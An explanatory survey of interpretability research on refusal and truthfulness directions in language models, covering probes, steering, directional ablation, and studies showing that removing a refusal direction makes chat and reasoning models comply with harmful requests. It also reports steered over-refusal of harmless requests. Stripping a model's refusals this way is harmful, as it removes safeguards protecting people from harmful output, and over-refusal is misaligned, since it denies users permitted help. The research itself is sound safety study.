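# Refusal and truthfulness directions in language models: what they show about single concepts and about separability

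## What does it mean for a language model to represent a concept as a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, try to work out what those numbers represent. They have often found that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning that the numbers shift in a particular way when the concept is present, and that deliberately shifting them that way changes what the model writes. Refusal and truthfulness have drawn particular attention. Removing a refusal direction makes a chat model refuse fewer requests, and adding it makes the model refuse more. A truthfulness direction is one along which the numbers differ between true and false statements, or between honest and dishonest outputs. It is harder to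 determine whether anyone can alter one such concept inside a model without changing the others.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received. If x is a token's vector at the start of a layer, the layer computes

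x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

and passes x_next on. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any point, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it, and the layers have no other channel between them. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a change at one layer can affect all later layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector a model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

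The design of the network gives no reason to expect each number in an activation to have its own meaning, with the 12th representing tense, for example, and the 13th politeness. If we rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or adds to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before with different numbers in every position. A pattern that survives such a rotation has to be a combination of many numbers, which is what a direction is.

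### The linear representation hypothesis

A direction r is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations. The projection of an activation h onto r is the dot product r · h, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It measures how far h extends along r.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. In the formulation of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, an activation is a weighted sum,

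h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is the direction of one feature of the input and each x is the degree to which that feature is present. The hypothesis does not say that the features themselves are simple. Working out whether a sentence is sarcastic may take many layers of nonlinear computation. Only the last step, from "sarcastic to degree x" to the activation, has to be linear.

The idea that a network spreads a concept over many units is old; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to Geoffrey Hinton's work of 1986. The modern version owes much to word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took the vectors that a small language model had learned for individual words and found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same amount. The vector for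 "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands very close to "queen". To solve "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and it runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal ones), to −1 for opposites. On 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, where guessing would succeed in a small fraction of a percent.

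Results of this kind depend a lot on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early set of analogies but below 30% on a larger one. Interest in the idea still grew. They count five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, some of them about animals or human number sense, and 447 more in 2025.

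One reason to expect linear structure is that most of the arithmetic inside a language model is linear, so the next layer can read a concept in a single step if it is stored along a direction. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises a theoretical account that derives this structure from next-token prediction combined with the tendencies of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. But Lee and colleagues point out that the existing proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experiments repeatedly find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and that this mismatch has no settled explanation.

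The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because any concept that turns out not to be a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. A study of the board game Othello shows how much the choice of concept matters. Researchers trained a model on game records and tried to read the board from its activations. Linear methods were only 62–75% accurate when the researchers looked for black and white pieces, but the same kind of method reached 99% when they looked for "my piece" and "your piece", relative to the player about to move.

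In the weighted-sum picture, concept directions can overlap, which matters a great deal for altering concepts. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly orthogonal directions, but for vastly more nearly orthogonal ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Elhage and colleagues showed in small artificial networks that training can pack in more features than there are dimensions, an arrangement they call superposition. The slight overlap between directions causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear faintly active. How far these results apply to large models has to be inferred.

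### Finding a direction

The simplest method is the difference in means. A researcher collects two contrasting sets of inputs, for instance true statements and false ones, runs the model on both, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token. With μ₊ and μ₋ as the average activations on the two sets,

v = μ₊ − μ₋ and r = v / |v|

Dividing the vector v by its length, the distance between the two averages, gives the direction r. Averaging cancels whatever varies independently of the contrast but keeps whatever correlates with it, so if the true statements also happen to be more familiar, v will partly reflect familiarity.

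The other common tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train to read a label from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a way of seeing what each layer of a network contributes. A typical probe computes

p(h) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is close to 1 for examples with the label and close to 0 for those without. The vector w, scaled to length 1, then serves as a direction.

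A common score for probes is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 9, 7 and 4, and two false ones score 5 and 1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false".

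A high score alone can mislead, because a flexible enough classifier can memorise its training data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control, which is to shuffle the labels at random, retrain the same probe, and see how much worse it does. Linear probes usually do much worse on the shuffled labels, as they should. More flexible probes often still do well, which suggests that they are memorising the labels. This is one argument for keeping probes linear, whether or not one believes the hypothesis.

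### Altering an activation along a direction

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes the activation's component along the direction:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

In a model with only two dimensions, a direction might be r = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation h = (5, 5). The projection of h onto r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the component of h along r is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting this component from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is the part of h at right angles to r. Its projection onto r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Steering with α = 2 would instead add 2r to h, giving (6.2, 6.6), whose projection onto r is 9.

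Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on something along a direction, while steering tests whether a push along that direction is enough to produce it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used both on refusal. The length of the vector matters for steering, where a longer push has more effect, but not for ablation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, single out the refusal study because Arditi and colleagues added the difference-in-means vector at full length and ablated only its direction, then took both results as evidence about one object. Each operation is sound, but they rest on slightly different assumptions about what the "refusal direction" is.

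All these methods start from a concept that the researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the activations. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are learned directions and nearly all the f's are zero for any given input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the f's at zero by penalising their total size. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such networks on 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. People then have to work out what each feature means by looking at the text that activates it.

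### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

If a probe can read a concept from a model's activations, the activations are correlated with the concept, but the model may not use that information. Belinkov attributes this gap to the fact that researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's score doesn't measure what the model does with the information. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, researchers trained a model on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it was useless for the task, yet a probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probing as a source of hypotheses that researchers need to confirm by intervention.

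Two directions can classify statements equally well but differ greatly in how much they change a model's output when added to its activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, extracted truthfulness directions from statements about cities, using difference in means and an ordinary trained probe, and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Both directions were about equally good at telling true statements from false. Then they added each direction to the activations of false statements in a 13-billion-parameter model. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the trained probe's direction scored 0.13. In a 70-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the size of the gap depends on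 the model as well as the methods.

A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor one for steering the model. Suppose a two-dimensional model stores truth along (1, 0) and topic along (0.6, 0.8), so that each activation is t × (1, 0) + s × (0.6, 0.8), with t = 1 for true statements, t = −1 for false ones, and s varying freely with the topic. Over many statements the topic averages out, so the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements points along (1, 0). A probe that classifies every statement correctly must be unaffected by topic, so it points along (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8). But adding this direction to an activation raises t by 1.25 and lowers s by 0.75, so steering with it would change the topic as well. Yao and colleagues make the general point that a difference between activations and a probe that reads them are different kinds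 of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The model has a direction for refusal" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that some vector tracks refusal, and that changing activations along it changes whether the model refuses. To test this, researchers need only compute the difference in mean activations between contrasting inputs, change activations along that difference, and count refusals before and after.

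A stronger claim is that the concept has only one direction. Finding a vector that works does not establish this, because others might work too. Suppose a later layer uses only the first coordinate of an activation. Adding (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) or (0.8, −0.6) raises that coordinate by 1, 0.6 or 0.8, so all three vectors would pass a steering test, even though the last two are orthogonal to each other. To find out how many directions a concept has, researchers have to keep looking after they find one that works.

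The third claim, separability, is that one can change the direction without disturbing other concepts. People often assume this without saying so. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three meanings of "linear representation" in use. In the first, a concept is a line in the space of activations or word vectors. In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector changes the concept "without changing other concepts". Someone who shows that a probe works and then calls the representation linear may seem to have shown all three.

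The two-dimensional model above has a valid truth direction, (1, 0), but truth is not separable from topic. Ablating the truth direction sets the first coordinate of every activation to zero, which changes the topic's contribution from s × (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8s). A later layer that reads topic along (0.6, 0.8) then receives 0.64s from that contribution instead of s. The ablation removes the truth signal as intended, but it also removes 36% of the topic signal, which an experimenter who measured only truth would miss.

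A cosine similarity near zero between two directions doesn't show that the concepts are separable. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly orthogonal. The angle also depends on the choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues show that stretching and shearing the last layer's activations, with a compensating change to the vectors for output words, can change the angles while leaving the model's predictions identical. For example, a shear that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.71. Evidence of separability has to come from changing one concept and measuring the other.

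Studies of a single concept mainly test the claim that a direction exists. Researchers pick a concept, find a vector for it, change the model's activations along that vector and count how often the target behaviour appears. Many also run general ability tests, which would detect broad damage to the model but not a shift in a neighbouring concept that nobody measured.

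## How was the refusal direction found, and what did changing it do?

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". In a 2024 NeurIPS paper, Arditi and colleagues traced this behaviour to a single direction in each of 13 chat models.

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted in April 2024, describes how the researchers first searched for a "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that make a model refuse. They found its rough outline but learned little from it. They then tried the simpler idea that many kinds of harmful request might all lead the model to represent one intermediate feature, which triggers the refusal. If so, erasing the feature should prevent refusals and inserting it should cause them.

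Researchers already had some evidence that inserting such a feature could make a model refuse more often. The preview cites a 2023 experiment in which Zou and colleagues added a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, and raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Steering models away from refusal had been less successful. One team had changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions this way, but not its open-ended replies.

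### Choosing one direction per model

The 13 models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, which anyone can download. For each model, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests.

A chat model receives each instruction inside a template, which adds the same few tokens after every instruction to mark where the reply should start. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything. The researchers recorded the activations at these tokens in every layer and computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions. Each combination of token and layer gives its own vector, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160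 candidate directions.

They then compared the candidates on a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept only directions that caused refusal when added and barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts when ablated, and chose the one whose ablation reduced refusal the most. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might only suppress the words that begin a refusal.

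### The two tests

In the ablation test, the researchers removed the chosen direction at every layer and every token while the model answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark whose ten categories include fraud, malware and disinformation. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list of common refusals, such as "As an AI assistant". The share of refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.01 in Llama-3 8B, and it fell in the other models too.

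Counting refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" can mislead, because a model that produced gibberish would also stop writing them. The researchers therefore used a second model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Unsafe replies became more common as refusals became rarer, so the models were responding to the requests and not just losing the ability to write a refusal.

For the opposite test, the researchers took 100 harmless instructions and added the difference-in-means vector, at full length, only at the layer it came from. Full length is a natural choice because it moves the average harmless activation at that point exactly onto the average harmful one. The models began to refuse ordinary requests. In an example from the preview, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

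Gemma's reply declined an innocent request and also described it as harmful, so it is unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for convenience, but write that it may stand for "harm" or "danger", or may not match any concept people have a word for. Later researchers have tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal inside models.

### In what sense the direction is necessary and sufficient

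On these prompts, removing the direction eliminated most refusals, and adding it produced refusals even when nothing in the request called for one. The direction was therefore necessary and sufficient for refusal here, but in a weaker sense than those words usually have.

A direction can be necessary for refusal without being the only thing refusal depends on. The model also has to understand the request and compose a reply, and damage to either ability might stop refusals too. There can also be other refusal directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports several. Ablating the direction also removes part of any concept that overlaps with it, so the refusals might have depended on that concept instead.

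Adding the refusal direction reliably causes refusal only while the rest of the model is in its usual state. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* describes directions for the character a model adopts toward the user. Steering a model toward a "compliant" persona suppressed refusal. Putting the refusal direction back at an earlier layer did not restore refusal, but putting it back in the late layers did. Something in the late layers can therefore override a refusal signal from earlier layers.

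In the preview of this work, the researchers selected directions only for their effect when ablated, and the same directions still caused refusals when added. The link between the two effects therefore does not result from choosing a vector that passed the addition test.

Another result in the preview is weaker evidence that refusal is one-dimensional than the researchers thought. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The leading component alone separated the two groups, and beyond a certain layer it matched the difference in means. The researchers considered this strong evidence, but when two well-separated groups of points are combined, the direction of greatest variation is usually the line between them. The result shows that the models sharply distinguish harmful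 from harmless instructions, and it bears only indirectly on refusal.

### Effects on general ability

The loss of refusals would mean little if ablation had also damaged the models' general abilities, so Arditi and colleagues compared scores with and without the direction on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The scores barely changed, and every model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of its original results. The main exception among the tests was TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell on questions about popular misconceptions.

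Small losses in accuracy can fall within a confidence interval. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so for a model that answers half of them correctly, the 99% interval extends about 3.5 percentage points in each direction. A drop of two or three points would be inside that range.

Some of the mildness was also built in, because the researchers had discarded candidates that disturbed harmless prompts too much. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token before ablation (P) and after it (Q):

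KL = Σ P(token) × log( P(token) / Q(token) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Its average over the harmless prompts had to stay below 0.1. Suppose a model gives one opening word a probability of 60% and another 40%, and ablation reverses them. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.08, which is within the limit. So the rule excluded directions that caused large changes but still allowed moderate ones, and it applied only to the first token of the reply. The benchmark scores are separate evidence because they played no part in the selection, but they describe directions already screened to exclude large effects on harmless prompts.

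A direction chosen by another rule may not pass a check on harmless prompts. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of refusal in AI agents, computed the same kind of difference vector in Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Command-R. It used the layer in the middle part of the network where this vector was longest, without considering the effect of ablation. Only Command-R's direction passed the check.

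Ablation can disturb harmless prompts because their activations can also have a nonzero projection onto the refusal direction. Suppose the average projection is 12 for harmful instructions and 3 for harmless ones. Ablation sets both to zero, which moves the harmless activations by 3 units on average, to a value that the model may rarely produce on its own.

### Does the direction exist before chat training?

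A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and decline some of them. To see when the refusal direction appears, Arditi and colleagues took the direction from each chat model and measured how strongly the corresponding base model expressed it. The base models also expressed it more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. This suggests that post-training linked refusal to a distinction the model could already make.

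Models can also refuse before chat training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues report that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a vector taken from the chat model could both cause and prevent refusals in the base model. Base models may have learned to refuse from text by other chatbots in their training data. LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, was an exception, as the researchers did not find that chat training had simply reinforced an existing mechanism in that model.

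*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the transfer both ways and found it unequal. The study compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example answers), and the finished Instruct model. The researchers extracted a refusal direction from each and tried it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

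| Direction from | Model altered | Harmful prompts refused, before and after ablation | Harmless prompts refused, before and after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Instruct | 0.98 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 1.00 |
| SFT | Instruct | 0.98 → 0.36 | 0.00 → 0.98 |
| Base | Instruct | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.08 |
| SFT | SFT | 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 1.00 |
| Base | SFT | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.85 |
| Base | Base | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.59 |

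The base model's own direction had very low cosine similarity to the directions from the other two versions and did almost nothing in the Instruct model. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a base model can respond to the chat model's direction, and express it more on harmful prompts, even when the largest average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts lies in a different direction. However, one cannot assume that a chat model will use a refusal direction taken from a base model.

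The SFT model is the hardest case in the table to explain. It refused every harmless prompt when its direction was added, but still refused 79% of harmful prompts when that direction was ablated. The direction the method found was therefore sufficient for refusal but not necessary. The most obvious explanation is that the model had other ways to produce a refusal, though the method may also have missed a better direction.

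### Replications on newer models

Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that a refusal direction exists, and do not claim to have found the best way to extract it. Their procedure uses several rules of thumb, they do not know how the model computes the direction from the text of a request, and they tested only open models. In the preview, they also doubted whether the result would hold for larger models or models fine-tuned in other ways. The models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so whether the result holds for newer models is now a practical question.

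The basic result has held up for ordinary chat models of the next generation. The Instruct row at the top of the table nearly matches the original finding for Llama-3 8B. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeats both tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B as a check on its method, and again finds fewer refusals after ablation and more after addition. It also uses WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ablation made the model less likely to refuse open-ended questions that it had mostly refused before. On multiple-choice versions, ablation hardly changed the probability of the correct letter, so the direction affected whether the model would answer far more than which answer it favoured.

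The direction also carries over between languages, within limits. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), researchers extracted a direction from English prompts and ablated it while the model read harmful prompts in other languages. They also did the reverse, starting from three other languages in which the model refuses reliably. The directions worked across languages in both cases, which would be surprising if they tracked particular English words.

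*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extends the test to languages with little training data. A direction from Belarusian, in which the model's safety training worked partially, transferred broadly to other languages. Directions from Bashkir and Tajik, in which it worked poorly, had little or no effect in any language. The method compares harmful requests with harmless ones, so it finds a refusal direction only if the model reacts to them differently. If the model seldom refuses, the average difference may reflect little more than the requests' subject matter.

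How developers train a model to refuse also affects its refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways: plain SFT, SFT on examples that include reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, each kind of training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from the directions the other methods produced. Plain SFT and ORPO gave directions more similar to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning examples.

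In Llama and Qwen models trained with SFT or ORPO, the refusal difference, relative to the size of the activations, was largest in the middle-to-late layers and then declined. In those trained on reasoning examples, it grew gradually through the network, with no sharp peak. The training method may not account for every difference, because the ORPO runs used a smaller dataset of about 11,000 pairs, while the others used 20,000 prompts. Still, a refusal direction is specific to one trained model, and a result for one version of Llama or Qwen may not hold for another with the same architecture.

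### Reasoning models

In an ordinary chat model, the choice between refusing and complying has to happen by the time the reply starts, which is why Arditi and colleagues looked at the tokens just before the reply. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so the choice can come much later.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, first tested whether a model's reasoning affects its decision to refuse. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each prompt they sampled five chains of thought, with five final answers per chain, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the model decided before it began to reason, scores should vary as much among answers that follow the same chain as among all answers to the prompt. In the Llama-based DeepSeek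 model, the average standard deviation was 0.21 across all answers to a prompt but 0.11 across answers that followed the same chain. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.045 to 0.003. At least part of the decision therefore happens during the reasoning.

The researchers then computed refusal directions, this time as the difference between cases where the model refused and cases where it complied. They computed one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. The two generally had low cosine similarity, which the researchers took as a sign that more than one direction contributes to refusal.

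Ablation still reduced refusals in every model. Removing the chain-of-thought direction cut the share of refusals on 487 prompts from 93% to 4% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 60% to 8% in Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek models started at 39% and 30% and ended below 4%. Many of these prompts were borderline, which may partly explain why the method looks about as effective here as in ordinary chat models. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, the average compliance score after the same ablation was only about 0.5 in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.7 and 0.9 in the DeepSeek models. Unfinished chains of thought counted as zero.

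Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested all four models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of hard reasoning puzzles. Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5–30% of their original value. When they removed the end-of-prompt direction from GPT-OSS-20B, 40% of its chains of thought on the 24 always-refused prompts never finished, up from 2%, and some turned into loops or gibberish.

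Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. They may be right, but the two studies also differ in their methods and benchmarks. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose layers for their effect on refusal and for coherent, complete output. They did not use the original study's KL limit on harmless prompts, which had screened out disruptive directions. Their benchmarks also require much longer answers. If an intervention causes a ruinous error at one token in 10,000, it spoils about 1% of 100-token answers but 63% of 10,000-token answers. The same small disturbance could therefore go unnoticed on MMLU but show up clearly in a long mathematical proof.

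## Is refusal governed by one direction or by several?

Arditi and colleagues kept only the best candidate direction in each model, so their tests do not show whether others would also work. In later studies, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*) searched for whole regions of directions that control the refusal of harmful requests, and Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

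### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found their directions by optimisation rather than by taking a difference in means. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and ablating it prevented them while leaving replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They then extended the search from single vectors to cones.

A cone, in their sense, contains every direction that one can make by adding up a few basis vectors in non-negative amounts:

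r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The N basis vectors b have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, and N is the dimension of the cone. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, which includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.8, −0.6). The definition rules out negative amounts of the basis vectors because a vector that causes refusal when added would tend to reduce refusal when subtracted. In a refusal cone, every direction has to pass the tests for a refusal direction, which is a much stronger requirement than having N separate vectors that pass.

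The researchers ran the search on seven chat models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They drew 256 directions at random from each cone, ablated them one at a time, and measured how often the model stopped refusing harmful requests. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but as they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at the fifth dimension, and the researchers suspect that this model has no five-dimensional cone. Results declined faster in small Qwen models than in large ones, perhaps because the small models' activations have fewer dimensions (1,536 in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest).

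The count of "up to five" is generous. Every direction in a cone should work by definition, but when the search found no basis whose vectors were all effective, the researchers kept the basis whose sampled directions worked best. Causing refusals was easier than preventing them, as it was in Du and colleagues' SFT model. In the Qwen models, nearly all directions caused refusals when added, even in the larger cones.

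Wollschläger and colleagues also found several refusal directions that meet a stricter criterion, which they call representational independence: ablating one direction barely affects how the others are expressed. They took this as evidence of more than one mechanism. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar view by examining how safety training shifts a model's activations. Several orthogonal directions predicted whether the model would refuse, and the single direction that best explained refusal looked like a combination of them.

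### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues took 11 categories of prompt from four benchmarks. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that the model is not qualified to give. Two concern things the model cannot do. "Unsupported" requests ask for tasks such as transcribing an audio file, and "humanizing" requests treat the model as if it had a body or a personal history. Two more cover requests that are too incomplete or too ambiguous to answer, and the last covers over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous. For each category, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

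In Gemma, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost orthogonal, at −0.06. The differences are too large to be sampling noise, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had an average similarity above 0.95. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for impossible or unclear requests.

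A similarity of about 0.5 could arise even if the categories have no common mechanism, because ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts. If A and B are the average activations for two categories and C is the average for the harmless prompts, the two differences are A − C and B − C, which both contain −C. When A, B and C are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity of the two differences is exactly 0.5, even though A and B are unrelated. The similarities therefore show that the directions differ but are weak evidence of how much they share.

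Joad and colleagues compared the directions' effects on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones. In this respect the directions had much the same effect, raising justified and unjustified refusals together. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which hardly changed the refusal rate in Qwen.

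Some of this agreement comes from the strength of the steering, since any directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look similar. At a strength of 60 instead of 100, every direction still made Gemma refuse at least 94% of the harmful prompts, but the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 47% for the incomplete-request direction to 100% for several of the safety directions. The safety directions reached saturation at a lower strength, so the directions are not interchangeable at a given strength even though their curves have a common shape.

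The directions differed most clearly in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When Gemma was steered along the humanizing or unsupported direction, all of its refusals cited its limits as an AI. Along the incomplete-request direction, 76% treated the request as unclear. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model might reply that it was an AI and incapable of stealing, or that it did not understand the question, depending on the direction. Llama followed the pattern less closely, and its most common reason under humanizing steering was safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that steering can change the stated reason between a lack of knowledge and a concern about safety.

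The reasons could come from the topics of the prompts used to compute each direction. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote one category's prompts to invite another kind of refusal while keeping their topics, then recomputed the direction. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted the reasons by a few refusals each, and two had no such effect.

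Ablation gave much less uniform results than steering. On prompts that Gemma had always refused, removing a direction derived from safety prompts cut refusals to 15% or less in the safety, content-policy and over-refusal categories, but 34–45% of refusals remained for humanizing, unsupported, incomplete and indeterminate requests. The researchers also ablated each category's own direction and measured the share of refusals that disappeared across all categories. In Gemma, none of the 11 directions removed more than about 14% of refusals. In Qwen, the share removed ranged from about 1% to well over half.

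Joad and colleagues take the poor transfer as a sign that refusal has several components. However, most of Gemma's safety directions also failed on safety prompts. The one computed from general safety prompts removed only 2.5% of refusals across the safety, content-policy and over-refusal categories, while the other safety-derived direction nearly eliminated them. Part of the failure must therefore come from how the researchers computed the category directions. Directions computed from a mixture of all 11 categories did better on average, removing 27–46% of refusals depending on the model and the mixture, which is consistent with a common component. The effect also varied widely with the prompts in the mixture.

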